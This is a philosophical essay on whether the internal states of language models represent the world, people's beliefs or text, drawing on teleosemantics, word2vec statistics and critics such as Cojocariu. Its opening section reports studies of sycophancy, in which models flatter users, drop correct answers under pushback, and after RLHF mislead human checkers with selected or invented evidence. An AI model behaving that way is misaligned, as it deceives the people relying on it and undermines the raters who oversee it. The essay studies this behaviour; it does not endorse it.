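Real judges don't rate answers on truth alone, and they often favour sycophantic answers, which agree with people or flatter them at the expense of being correct. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined about 15,000 pairs of answers from a human preference dataset published by Anthropic. They used a language model to describe how the answers in each pair differed, and a statistical model to find which differences predicted the judges' choices. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors.

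This alone doesn't show that the judges preferred falsehoods, since users' beliefs are often true. So Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and compared truthful answers with sycophantic ones that endorsed the misconception. They scored the answers with the preference model that Anthropic had used in training its Claude 2 chatbot. When the truthful answer only contradicted the user, the sycophantic one scored higher 95% of the time. A truthful answer that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic one, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. People also usually preferred the truthful answer with an explanation, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

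The same researchers asked several chatbots factual questions and then challenged their answers with a remark such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. It may still have had a state for the right answer, since it had just given that answer. A model could have one state that correctly tracks Australia's capital and another that tracks what the user wants to hear, and the second could determine the output. The model's final answer would then be false, even though its state for the capital didn't misrepresent anything.

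Tuning may not be the only source of sycophancy. Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, found that large models already tended to repeat users' views before tuning, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback did little to change this. People often write to others who agree with them, so a model could learn sycophancy from ordinary text. Sycophancy is therefore weak evidence about what the judges selected for, and studies of the judges' own choices are more useful.

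Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether tuning makes it harder for people to notice a model's mistakes. They asked people to decide within a few minutes whether the model's answers were correct, and compared their verdicts with the known answers. For questions about long passages, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers from the model before this tuning and 65.1% after it. For short computer programs, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The tuned model was no better at either task, but it defended its wrong answers more convincingly, for example with selected or invented evidence.

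The time limit affects what we can conclude, because people with an afternoon to read the passage or test the program would presumably have caught more of the mistakes. But developers need many comparisons, and paid judges usually can't spend an afternoon on each.

OpenAI ran into the problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, and users soon noticed that the model praised poor ideas and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but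 a trial with a small number of users had gone well.

A user's thumbs-up is poor evidence that an answer is true, because people often ask questions when they don't know the answer. A hired judge with a reference book is better able to tell. The same training process can use both kinds of rating, and a state that improves one may worsen the other.

Some sycophancy has little to do with factual accuracy. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ELEPHANT* that earlier work measured only agreement with beliefs that users had stated and researchers could check. They also consider answers that protect a person's self-image too much. If a man asks whether he was right to miss his sister's wedding and a chatbot reassures him, it may have given bad advice without getting any checkable fact wrong. Judges who like such reassurance are selecting for something other than truth, but they aren't necessarily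 selecting against true answers to factual questions, such as what a country's capital is.

### How good do the judges have to be?

Suppose many judges compare "Canberra" with "Sydney", and 80% of them mark "Canberra". If the two answers start with equal probabilities and *β* is 1, the average loss is lowest when σ equals 0.8, which happens when the model gives "Canberra" four times the probability of "Sydney". If only 55% of the judges are right, the model ends up giving "Canberra" about 1.2 times the probability of "Sydney". At 50%, tuning favours neither answer, and below that it favours "Sydney".

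Occasional mistakes by judges therefore weaken selection for the true answer but don't reverse it. Shared mistakes do more damage, because most judges may then favor the same wrong answer.

An alarm can be about predators even if it is usually wrong, because false alarms do nothing to preserve the animal's habit of fleeing. Judges can't be wrong that often and still select for states about the world, because when a judge approves a false answer such as "Sydney", tuning strengthens whatever produced it just as much as if it had been true. If the judges were wrong 19 times out of 20, the one correct verdict couldn't explain why the model's states survived.

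So a history of true and rewarded answers is not enough to defend Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument. We also need to know whether an answer's truth made a difference to its reward. It often will when judges know the facts or have time to check them, but if they rely on confidence, fluency or agreement with their own views, a state could survive because it makes answers sound right.

Sycophancy doesn't prevent other states in the same model from having functions that concern the world. A peacock's eyes are for seeing, even though its tail is for attracting peahens. If judges tend to reward both truth and agreement, tuning can keep one state because it tracks capital cities and another because it tracks users' opinions. Difficulty arises when we can't separate the two states' contributions, or when judges reward truth only when it coincides with something else they like.

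The argument can fail for a particular task, as it does in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Their tuning made answers about long passages more persuasive but no more accurate. Some of the model's states may still have tracked what happened in a passage, and pre-training may have given them that function, but we have no good reason to think this tuning selected them for it. The result doesn't give us similar grounds for doubt about capitals, which a judge can look up in seconds.

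So imperfect rating limits the argument from post-training but doesn't defeat it. Coelho Mollo and Millière already restrict their claim to subjects where tuning has emphasised accuracy. The restriction should be tighter, because telling judges to reward accuracy isn't enough if they can't recognise it. A company might tell its judges to prefer the more accurate description of a rare disease, but give them only two minutes and no medical reference. Their choices might then depend almost entirely on how the answers were written.

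Human ratings may select for states about facts the judges don't know. If tuning kept a mechanism because its answers about common diseases were true, and the same mechanism produces the model's states for rare diseases, those states may inherit functions that no judge could have tested directly. Researchers would have to find such a mechanism, show that its accuracy on common diseases helped it survive tuning, and check that the model uses it for rare diseases instead of giving answers that merely sound medical.

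Even when judges are reliable, we can't determine from their reliability alone whether a state was selected to track the facts or the judges' beliefs, because the two agree. For example, a judge accepts the answer "Canberra" because she believes, correctly, that it is the capital of Australia.

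## Do the selected states represent the world, people's beliefs or the text?

Canberra is the capital of Australia, so many people believe it is, and some of them write sentences like "Parliament returned to Canberra, the capital, on Monday." Pre-training on these sentences strengthens a state that makes "Canberra" more probable after a question about Australia's capital. Later, a judge who believes Canberra is the capital prefers that answer, and tuning strengthens the state again.

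The state is at the end of a causal chain that runs from a fact to people's beliefs, then to their sentences, and then to the model. It carries information about the fact, the beliefs and the sentences, because each usually matches the one before it. When the model answers "Canberra", the answer is true, people agree with it, and it is how a text would probably continue. We therefore can't tell from the model's success which of the three the state represents.

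### Selection of and selection for

In the 1980s the philosopher Elliott Sober described a child's toy, a closed tube containing balls of several sizes. Discs divide the tube into levels, and each disc has smaller holes than the one above. All the balls of one size have the same colour, and the smallest are green. When a child shakes the tube, the green balls end up at the bottom. Sober says that there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because their size let them through the holes and their colour made no difference.

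For teleosemanticists, what a state represents depends on what it was selected for, so carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. If every text about Canberra happened to come from a website with a blue background, the model's state for Canberra would carry information about blue backgrounds, but the backgrounds would not have helped preserve that state.

Unlike the blue backgrounds, every link in our chain helped to preserve the state. The fact about Canberra did, since people wouldn't have believed it or written it down otherwise, and so did their beliefs and their sentences. Sober's distinction rules out properties that merely accompany the cause of success, but we can't use it to decide how far back to go when several things in a row are causes. The frog problem is hard for the same reason.

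We can compare the links by imagining a change in one while the others stay the same. If Australia had moved its capital without anyone noticing, the training text would have been the same, and so would pre-training. Changing the sentences while the capital stayed the same would have changed pre-training. In the frog's case, by contrast, the fly both causes the frog's state and feeds the frog. In pre-training, the next token determines whether a state helped, and that token is text, just like the input that caused the state.

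### What word2vec's vectors match

For most models, we can't write down exactly which pattern in the text the states match. We can for word2vec, a program that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, which learns a fixed vector for each word. A talk at Umeå University applied teleosemantics to language models starting with word2vec, because it has no fine-tuning and no attention mechanism, which transformers use to adjust a word's vector to its context.

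In one common version, the program collects pairs of words that occur close together in a text. For every real pair it makes several fake ones by replacing the second word with a random word from the text. Each word has one vector for when it comes first in a pair and another for when it comes second. The program scores a pair by taking the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. Training adjusts the vectors so that real pairs get high scores and fake pairs get low ones.

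The scores turn out to match a known statistic, called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(*w*, *c*) = ln [*P*(*w*, *c*) / (*P*(*w*) × *P*(*c*))]

Here *P*(*w*, *c*) is the share of real pairs that consist of *w* followed by *c*, *P*(*w*) is the share that begin with *w*, and *P*(*c*) is the share that end with *c*. The PMI is 0 if the two words occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they do so more often.

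Suppose a text yields a million pairs, of which 200 begin with "Canberra" and 1,000 end with "capital". We would expect 200 × 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.2 pairs of "Canberra" with "capital" by chance. If there are 20, that is 100 times as many as expected, and the PMI is ln 100, or 4.61.

In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that, if the vectors are long enough, the scores that minimise the program's loss are:

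**w** · **c** = PMI(*w*, *c*) − ln *k*

where *k* is the number of fake pairs for each real one. The example shows why. If *k* is 5, the program makes 1,000 fake pairs that begin with "Canberra", and on average one of them ends with "capital". It therefore processes this pair 20 times as a real pair and once as a fake one, so the odds that the pair is real are 20 to 1. The best score is the logarithm of these odds, ln 20, or 3.00, which equals 4.61 − ln 5.

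The best scores can be arranged in a table with a row for every first word and a column for every second word. The program never builds this table, but its vectors implicitly factorise it. This means we can rebuild the table from the vectors, much as we can rebuild a multiplication table from the numbers along its edges. Vectors used in practice are too short to reproduce the table exactly, so they only approximate it.

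The truth of the sentences doesn't affect the table. "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" raises the score for "Sydney" and "capital" just as much as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" does. Events in Australia can't change which vectors do best unless they change the counts. So it is hard to argue that training selected these vectors for matching anything beyond the counts.

Some vectors of this general kind seem to reflect knowledge of the world. Williams mentions an early language model in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". But counts of which words appear near each other could also explain this, since people often write "she" near "queen" and "throne" near both "king" and "queen".

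Knowing which statistic a state matches doesn't always tell us what it represents. Biologists can describe the patterns of light that excite a frog's prey detector, but Millikan holds that the detector represents food. The reason to say that word2vec's vectors represent only the counts is that nothing else determined whether the vectors did well.

This conclusion may not extend to larger models. A transformer predicts a token from all the text before it, and most long passages occur only once, so a table of pairs is of limited use. The model may do better with intermediate states that track something else, as Othello-GPT's states track the discs on the board.

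### From the text to people's beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reaches a similar conclusion about larger models. It assesses them by the requirements of teleosemantics and finds that the main difficulty is their history of selection, whereas Goldstein and Levinstein think that training meets this requirement. The ICML paper holds that the states of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics (facts about which words appear together), and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards what people believe, as expressed in texts and in annotators' verdicts.

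We can argue for this view as follows:

1. A state represents what selection favoured it for carrying information about.
2. In pre-training, a state survives if it helps to predict the text, whether or not the text is true.
3. In tuning on human ratings, a state survives if it helps to produce answers that judges approve, and judges approve what they believe.
4. So pre-training favours states for carrying information about patterns of words, and tuning favours them for carrying information about beliefs.

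*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a post about interpreting the insides of models, supports the second premise with the example "Santa exists". We would call this sentence false whether a model produced it or we read it in Wikipedia. But if the text was likely to continue that way, the model predicted well, and nothing in its pre-training makes the output a mistake. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* also describes what models learn as "second-order regularities", or patterns in how people describe the patterns they find in the world.

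Williams accepts the second premise too, but his view of tuning differs from the ICML paper's. He argues that when a judge rejects an answer because it is false, its falsity helps cause the change in the model. Tuning therefore selects against such answers "in virtue of their semantic inappropriateness", not because they are improbable.

These two descriptions of tuning are compatible. The judge disbelieved "Sydney" because it was false, and she rejected it because she disbelieved it. The two sides disagree about which cause determines the content of the model's state, so neither can settle the question just by showing that its preferred factor was a cause.

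The third premise also leaves out some causal steps. The judge's belief affects the model only through the button she presses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model's scores also come between her choice and the change in the model. If the nearest cause determined content, tuned states would represent those scores and not anyone's beliefs. Someone who traces the causes back to the belief needs a reason to stop there instead of going on to the fact.

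A similar problem affects the claim about pre-training, where the nearest cause of each adjustment is one token in one document. No single token explains why a state lasted, so a natural explanation is a pattern across many documents. That pattern can be explained in turn. For example, "Canberra" often occurs near "capital" because Canberra is the capital.

The ICML paper also argues that a system can understand matters that concern the world without having states directed at the world. A gambler who knows nothing about horses can pick a fair number of winners by backing whichever horse has the shortest odds, because the odds reflect the bets of other people, some of whom know about horses. In the same way, a model with states about people's beliefs could give true answers about capitals as long as people were usually right. This seems plausible for giving answers, but it is less clear that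 we would say the gambler understands racing. Because a model could answer well in this way, we can't infer from its good answers that its states are about the world.

### A hundred claims

Suppose a model calls each of 100 claims true or false, and tuning rewards it when judges agree with its verdict. The judges are right about 90 of the claims and wrong about 10. The model's verdicts might depend on a state that follows the judges' beliefs, on one that follows the facts, or on neither.

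| What the verdicts follow | Rewards on the 90 claims judged correctly | Rewards on the 10 claims judged wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judges' beliefs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| The facts | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Neither (guessing) | about 45 | about 5 | about 50 |

If a state of each kind develops and they compete, the one that follows beliefs does best. It earns 10 more rewards than the one that follows the facts, all 10 for false verdicts. Its match with the judges' beliefs explains all 100 of its rewards, including those 10, which its match with the facts can't explain. Most teleosemanticists should therefore say that this state represents what people believe.

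It is harder to say what the state that follows the facts represents. If the only alternative is guessing, the state receives 90 rewards against about 50, so training preserves it. The versions of teleosemantics then differ on what it represents.

On Papineau's version, the behaviour is calling a claim true. If the end of this behaviour is a reward, the state represents whatever ensures the reward, which is that the judges believe the claim. The state then misrepresents the judges' beliefs 10 times, even though it matches the facts every time. We could avoid this odd result with Papineau's specific functions. Perhaps the model's answering mechanism performs its function when it gives a true verdict, even if a judge fails to recognise it, just as a frog's prey-catching system does when it catches a fly. But the history fits "give the verdict that people believe" just as well, because all 90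 of the rewarded verdicts were both true and believed.

Millikan looks at the past occasions that explain why the state survived, which are the 90 rewarded verdicts. On those occasions the state corresponded to both the facts and the judges' beliefs. The correspondence with beliefs explains the rewards directly, while the correspondence with facts explains them only if we add that the judges knew the facts. Millikan could treat the judges' knowledge as a Normal condition, so her version seems to allow either answer, though beliefs explain the rewards more directly, which is a reason to prefer them.

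On Shea's version, a correlation doesn't determine content if it explains a system's success only through another correlation. The state's match with the facts helped it earn rewards only because the judges' beliefs also matched the facts. So if training stabilised approval, this version favours the judges' beliefs as the content. If training stabilised true answers, as Williams's account of tuning suggests, it favours the facts. Approval fits this history better, because the 10 true verdicts that the judges disbelieved earned no reward.

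Dretske's and Neander's versions favour the view that the state represents the facts. In Dretske's strict sense, the state indicates the facts, because it matches them on all 100 claims, but not the judges' beliefs, which it matches on only 90. Neander asks what the system responds to. The judges give their verdicts only after the model has answered, so the state isn't responding to their beliefs about the claim. It responds to text, possibly as a means of responding to the facts that the text reports, though this extends her theory beyond perception. Coelho Mollo and Millière's requirement also allows the state to represent the facts, since the state carries information about them and survived because it did. But it also carries information about the judges' beliefs, so Coelho Mollo and Millière would need a further reason to prefer the facts.

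So versions of teleosemantics that base content on what a state responds to tend to favour content about the world, while those that base it on what made the state's use successful tend to favour content about a nearer link in the causal chain. This is awkward for defenders of content about the world, because Dretske's and Neander's versions, which are of the first kind, are the ones that Mann and Pain leave open to Hutto and Myin's objection about truth.

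### Which kind of state will develop?

A state can follow the judges' mistakes only if those mistakes are predictable. Suppose the 100 claims are about long multiplications and the judges make 10 careless slips. A general method for multiplying will earn 90 rewards, and no state could earn more on new multiplications without a way to predict the judges' slips. The best available state therefore follows the correct products. If the judges instead share 10 popular misconceptions, the same misconceptions probably appear in the training text, and the model can learn them.

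Most subjects are somewhere in between. If six of the 10 mistakes were slips and four were popular misconceptions, a state that followed common opinion would earn 94 rewards and one that followed the facts would earn 90. We should expect more selection for tracking beliefs where many people make the same mistake than where their mistakes are scattered.

Even a perfect score of 100 wouldn't show that the model had no states about the facts. It might use one state that tracks the facts and a second that reverses the verdict when a claim is a popular misconception. The model would then agree with the judges every time, with the first state alone accounting for 90 of the rewards and the reversals for the other 10. Williams imagines a pre-trained model that works in a similar way when a prompt calls for incorrect geography. To test whether a tuned model works like this, researchers could suppress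 the suspected second state and see whether more of the model's answers were true.

The people who wrote the training text are mostly not the people who rate the answers, so it is also misleading to treat "people's beliefs" as a single link in the chain. Suppose a journalist in Canberra writes about parliament, and years later a rater in Nairobi, who learned her capitals from a school atlas, approves an answer that the journalist's article helped to produce. They agree because both beliefs go back to the same fact, that Canberra is Australia's capital. Two people who have never met also usually agree about arithmetic because both have worked out the right answer. The shared fact explains why states formed from one person's sentences so often lead to answers that another person approves.

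This gives us a reason to trace the chain back past beliefs. The reason isn't conclusive, because shared misconceptions also produce agreement between strangers, and many people believe things about capitals only because they have read the same kinds of text. But it weakens the ICML paper's conclusion about tuning, because if we appealed only to beliefs, we would have to treat the agreement between the writers and the judges as luck.

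*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) gives a different reason for doubting that models represent the world. People supply the text and the ratings and could alter either, so nothing guarantees that a model stays connected to the facts. This is true, but a selected-effects function depends on what happened in the past and needs no such guarantee. An experimenter could raise generations of frogs on moving pellets, and their descendants' detectors might end up with a different function, but that wouldn't change what wild frogs represent. Likewise, a model trained on honest ratings doesn't lose its content because someone could have trained it on dishonest ones.

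### Texts and their uses

Another argument that models represent text doesn't depend on teleosemantics. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, treats a language model as an epistemic tool, which people use to learn about something else, as they use a city map or a scientist's equations. He then asks what determines what such a tool represents.

Ruyant argues that resemblance isn't enough to determine what a language model represents, because the model mixes grammar, facts, anecdotes and its makers' aims, and no single thing has a structure like that. Users' intentions aren't enough either. Someone who uses a map of Lisbon to get around Brussels is misusing the map, which still represents Lisbon. Ruyant therefore appeals to norms of appropriate use, set by a tool's makers, by institutions or by established practice.

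He concludes that, by this standard, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts. This class differs from the text people actually write because developers remove duplicate passages and texts with blacklisted words, and filter out texts that differ too much from trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Tuning then adds more specific standards, such as being helpful. On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is an imagined example of a text that meets the developers' standards, and any connection between its words and the world comes from the reader's imagination.

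Ruyant gives several reasons for denying that the outputs represent the world directly. Tokens are often fragments, as when a model divides "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and these fragments don't stand for parts of anything in the world. Developers call the systems models of language and trained them on texts, not on the things the texts describe. He admits that these reasons are debatable. The letters in a newspaper don't stand for parts of the world either, but the newspaper can still report a flood. A historian who knows about a battle only from texts still learns about the battle.

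Ruyant's conclusion is also about what users should take the whole model to represent, and it doesn't settle what the model's inner states represent. One of his constraints on appropriate texts is factual, so a model that produces appropriate texts about Australia may need a state that tracks the country's capital.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) also appeals to people's purposes but allows for more content about the world. It proposes replacing etiological functions, which come from a causal history and include selected-effects functions, with "deployment functions". A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing, and the function of each part is what it contributes to doing it. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, then a state that helps by carrying information about capitals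 has the function of carrying that information, whatever training rewarded.

This works even if nobody knows what the part does. Ancient Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fractures. The Romans didn't know about these plates, but the minerals arguably had the function of forming them, because that is how they helped the concrete last. The proposal's main argument against etiological functions is that researchers who look inside models usually want to explain how the parts contribute to the tasks people now use the models for, and training may have rewarded something different.

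However, appealing to a state's use instead of its history doesn't settle whether it represents facts or beliefs either. Suppose people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, and it relies on the state that followed the judges' beliefs, which contributes to true answers 90% of the time. We could say that the state does this by tracking beliefs, which are usually true, or by tracking the facts, with people's beliefs as its evidence. The answer may also vary with the use. If a polling company used the same model to estimate what the public believes, the state might represent beliefs when the company uses it and facts when the chatbot does, even though the two copies of the model were identical.

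### Vague and unfamiliar contents

There may be no single right answer. A state's history might not settle whether the state is about Australia's capital or about what people believe the capital to be. If so, when people were wrong about the capital, it would be indeterminate whether the state was in error. This would matter little for subjects on which people are almost always right, but where popular opinion is often mistaken, we could not say whether many of the model's states were accurate.

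Some states may have more definite contents because the model uses them in many ways, as Papineau argues in the case of the kimu. Suppose a model uses one state to answer questions about Australia's capital, the location of its parliament and where most foreign embassies are. Someone who wrongly thinks that Sydney is the capital may still know that parliament meets in Canberra. A state that followed this person's beliefs would have to give Sydney for the first question and Canberra for the second, while a state that followed the facts could give Canberra for all three. If one state helps with many such questions, the facts explain its success better than any one belief does.

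The content might also be something that people have no concept for. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models' contents could be partly or wholly "alien", because their training histories and conditions of success are so unlike ours. Models might track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward without dividing the world up as we do.

Imagine a state that becomes more active the safer it is to name a city as a country's capital. It is very active for Paris, less so for Canberra, and slightly active for Sydney. It is moderately active for both La Paz, where Bolivia's government sits, and Sucre, the country's constitutional capital. Its activity depends on the facts, how many people know them and how often people write about them. A state like this could help a model both predict text and get good ratings. It could also misrepresent, for example by being very active for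 a city that hardly anyone would accept as the capital. We can describe its content in a phrase, but we have no ordinary concept for it, because we usually want to know either what the capital is or what people think it is.

Other states might not capture distinctions that we care about. If two situations lead people to write the same things, pre-training does little to make a model distinguish them. Dalla Riva (2026) uses small language models as "laboratory organisms" to study selection among representations, and argues that post-training and selection between models can recover missing distinctions, given explicit assumptions about heredity, variation and selection.

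Researchers could easily miss a state's content if it is unfamiliar. A probe trained to separate capitals from other cities would probably work well on the state that tracks how safe an answer is, since that state is usually more active for capitals. The probe would appear to have found a state about capitals. To tell the difference, researchers would have to check whether the state's activity for cities like Sydney, La Paz and Sucre followed the facts, popular opinion or some mixture that no human category fits.

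## Is content gained this way borrowed from the people who do the selecting?

Even if researchers established that one of a model's states is about the capital of Australia, someone could still object that the content doesn't belong to the model. Wolfgang Stegemann, the reader who compared language models to thermometers, made this objection in his comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary. He wrote that meaning enters a model "from outside, through attribution", and pointed to the people who produce the training text, set the training targets and interpret the outputs. But these people do different things, and a model could depend on them in different ways.

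### Three charges of dependence

One objection is that the content exists only in a reader's interpretation. The magnet on Anna's fridge has only this kind of content, because it means nothing once she and her flatmate forget their agreement. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of ants that happen to trace a word in the sand. The word means something only to someone who can read it. If a model's states were like the ants' word, they would have no intrinsic content.

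Another objection is that a language model's content could not have arisen without other beings that already had content. This is true, since without people there would be no training text and no ratings. But much of what people think also depends on others in this way. Anna believes there is milk in the fridge because her flatmate told her, and the belief is still hers.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish basic representations, which don't get their content from other states that have content, from complex ones, which partly do. Cells that detect edges are probably basic, while cells that detect shapes are complex because they rely on the edge detectors. The sentences people utter are also complex, since their meaning depends on the speakers' beliefs and intentions, but Coelho Mollo and Millière still count that meaning as intrinsic. So a state can get some of its content from other states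 that have content without needing an interpreter.

The remaining objection, that the content consists in the selectors' own content and would change with theirs, could mean two things. It might mean that people could change the content of a model's states just by deciding to, as Anna and her flatmate could decide tonight that the magnet means it is bin day, without changing anything about the magnet. In that case the states would have only derived content. But the objection might mean only that the states would have had different content if the raters had rewarded different answers. That would not make their content derived, because a frog's states would also have had different content if its ancestors had lived on something other than flies.

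On a selected-effects theory, the content of a model's states depends on their history of selection, so it doesn't change when the raters' opinions do. If everyone who had rated a model's answers changed their minds about Australia, its states would keep the same content until somebody trained the model again. The proposal to base content on deployment functions is more vulnerable to the charge that the content is borrowed, because on that view a company can change what a state represents by putting the model to a new use.

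Even if a state turns out to represent what people believe rather than the facts, it doesn't follow that its content belongs to those people. When Anna thinks about what her flatmate believes, the thought is still Anna's.

### What selects the frog and what selects the model

Cojocariu argues that a model's content would be borrowed even if we accept most of what Coelho Mollo and Millière say about training. He agrees that training is a real process of selection and that a causal chain leads from fires, through the people who write about them, to the states of a model. His objection concerns the standard used in that selection.

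A frog whose detector misfires too often goes hungry, so the flies that the detector represents help determine whether detectors of that kind persist. Cojocariu thinks that three things coincide in the frog but not in a language model: how selection acts, where the standard of success comes from, and what success is. Selection acts on the frog through its encounters with the world, its standard of success comes from its own bodily needs, and success means staying alive. Selection acts on the model through language, its standard comes from raters, who know about the world because they live in it, and success means producing adequate text.

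He doesn't think it helps that raters reward accuracy, because he thinks the grounding is in the rater. A rater compares an answer with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a number that makes similar text more or less probable.

Cojocariu concludes that teleosemantics works only if selection takes place in a medium that puts the organism in contact with the things its states carry information about. He says nobody noticed this limit because every organism philosophers applied the theory to met this condition. On his view, teleosemantics redescribes a connection the organism already has with its surroundings and can't supply one that is missing.

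Part of his argument depends on a view of experience that goes well beyond this limit. He holds that a cat tracking a mouse is already connected to the mouse without language and, as Hutto and Myin also think, without content. A child who learns the word "cat" attaches it to a pattern left by her own encounters with cats. Text can pass on how people use the word but not those encounters. If reference requires experience of this kind, a text-bound model can't refer to anything. But that conclusion depends on a theory of reference that most teleosemanticists reject, so they need a reason to accept the limit that doesn't assume that theory.

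The biological cases are less clear than Cojocariu suggests. He writes that in biology the organism whose states acquire content is always the one whose survival provides the selection pressure. But worker honeybees hardly ever reproduce, and their dances persist because they help the queen's offspring. A chick's begging calls get it food only if its parents respond, so the parents' perceptions help determine which calls succeed. Cojocariu could answer that the relevant unit is the whole colony or family, whose members all depend on food. That is reasonable, but he would have to give up the claim that the standard must come from the needs of the animal that has the state.

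Cojocariu would have to show that contact is what makes selection produce content, and the classic examples do not show this either. They all fall within the limit, but frogs, bees and bacteria are also all made of cells, and nobody takes that to be a condition on having content. Teleosemanticists usually say that a state is about whatever explains why the state persisted, and a fact can help explain its persistence through a judge who knows it.

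### The photograph and the copied map

Cojocariu also considers the reply that a model's states are about the world because they match its structure, as Othello-GPT's states match the board. A photograph of a cat preserves the cat's shape and colours, and light from the cat produced it. Yet he thinks no one would say that the photograph refers to the cat, since it is only a trace. An AI-generated picture could look the same even though no cat was photographed. He thinks language models are like the generated picture, because they match the world's structure without having had contact with the world.

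This is a good argument against the view that resemblance is enough for reference, but Coelho Mollo and Millière don't hold that view. The generated picture is also an odd example of something with no causal link to cats, because the program that made it could draw a cat only because its training data included photographs of cats. The picture does lack a link to any particular cat, but a model's state for frogs doesn't have to be about a particular frog.

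The photograph is the harder case because the camera's makers designed it to record whatever is in front of it, so the picture seems to have both a function and a causal link to the cat. But Coelho Mollo and Millière also require a system to use a state because of the information it carries, and a camera does nothing with its pictures. A language model does use its states, since later layers compute the output from what earlier layers produced. A camera that tracks a face to keep it in focus would be a closer comparison, and it is harder to deny that something in such a camera represents where the face is.

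Cojocariu adds that a map drawn from other maps preserves the geography of a place the mapmaker has never visited. This seems to help his opponents, because a map of Lisbon copied from another map is still a map of Lisbon, and it is wrong if it leaves out a bridge. A map's content is derived because a map needs readers, and that is as true of a map made by surveying every street as it is of a copy.

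### Settlers on Mars

Suppose settlers on Mars bring a language model trained on Earth. Gravity on Mars is 0.38 times as strong, so the settlers gradually start to use "heavy" and "light" differently. "Outside" now brings to mind a place that would kill them, and their talk about the weather is about dust storms instead of rain. The model will keep suggesting a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' own text. Cojocariu calls the model a map of Earth "connected to nothing underfoot" and concludes that its states vary with text about a world, not with the world itself.

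The model's suggestion would certainly be bad advice, but it can be bad advice only if it is about going outside. Suppose a settler on Mars asks how much a 10-kilogram crate weighs, and the model answers 98 newtons. On Mars the crate weighs about 37 newtons. The model has given the right figure for the wrong planet, so its content seems outdated rather than missing. Cojocariu's own description also suggests that the model has content, since a map of Earth is about Earth.

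A frog wouldn't adjust either. If the settlers kept one in a dome where the only small, dark, moving things were scraps of plastic, it would keep snapping at them. Hunger wouldn't change its detector, although selection might change its descendants' detectors. Cojocariu still regards the frog as connected to its world. So a system's failure to adjust to a new world doesn't show that its states were never about the old one.

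He has another argument, which doesn't depend on adjustment. A fly controls the frog's detector while it is present, and the detector stops firing when the fly leaves. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's states but don't control them in this way. This difference is real and may well separate perception from other kinds of state, but it can't be a condition on all content. A settler on Mars who remembers the rain in Lisbon has a memory about rain, even though Mars has no rain to trigger or correct it.

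The Mars case shows that the model relies on other people for corrections as well as for its original training. The settlers find out that crates are lighter by lifting them, whereas somebody has to tell the model. If a settler mentions in her prompt that she is on Mars, a present-day chatbot will probably give her better advice, because people have written a good deal about Mars without going there. We can't tell from this case whether the outdated content was about Earth or about what people wrote about Earth, since either would lead to the same bad advice.

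### Learning about uranium from other people

A child born in the settlement knows about rain only from books and her parents' stories, but when she says that it often rains in Lisbon, she is talking about rain. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on cases like this to answer critics who object that a model's links to the world pass through people. They reply that this concerns how the model's states came to have content, not whether they have it. Most of us can refer to uranium, quarks and ancient cities only because of what other people have told us. Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that a model's complete dependence on links through people is a substantial difference from the biological case.

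Teleosemanticists can't entirely separate whether a state has content from how the state came about. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's own view, the untrained model in Swamp LLM has no content because of how it came to be. So they can't dismiss an objection just because it concerns a state's history. They have to argue that learning from other people's words and verdicts is one of the histories that give a state content.

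Coelho Mollo and Millière also hold that a theory of basic content mustn't appeal to anything that already has content, since the explanation would then be circular. A judge's verdict on "Canberra" depends on her beliefs, which have content. So if tuning gives a state its content through such verdicts, that content isn't basic in their sense. The explanation still isn't circular, because the judge's beliefs have a history that doesn't involve the model. But we have to explain her beliefs' content before we can explain the model's, so Coelho Mollo and Millière should accept that the model's content could not have arisen without the content of her beliefs.

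### Contact with other things

People who have never encountered uranium can talk about it, but they have direct experience of other things. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad uses this point against a correspondent who had argued that language models are grounded through other people's experience, as a blind person's knowledge of colour is. Harnad agrees that most words can be connected to things through other words. Research on dictionaries that he took part in found that anyone who already knew a set of about 1,000 words could learn all the rest from definitions. But those 1,000 words can't depend on definitions too, or the learner would have nothing but a dictionary. Blind people build on what they have perceived and done themselves, as did Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind as a small child.

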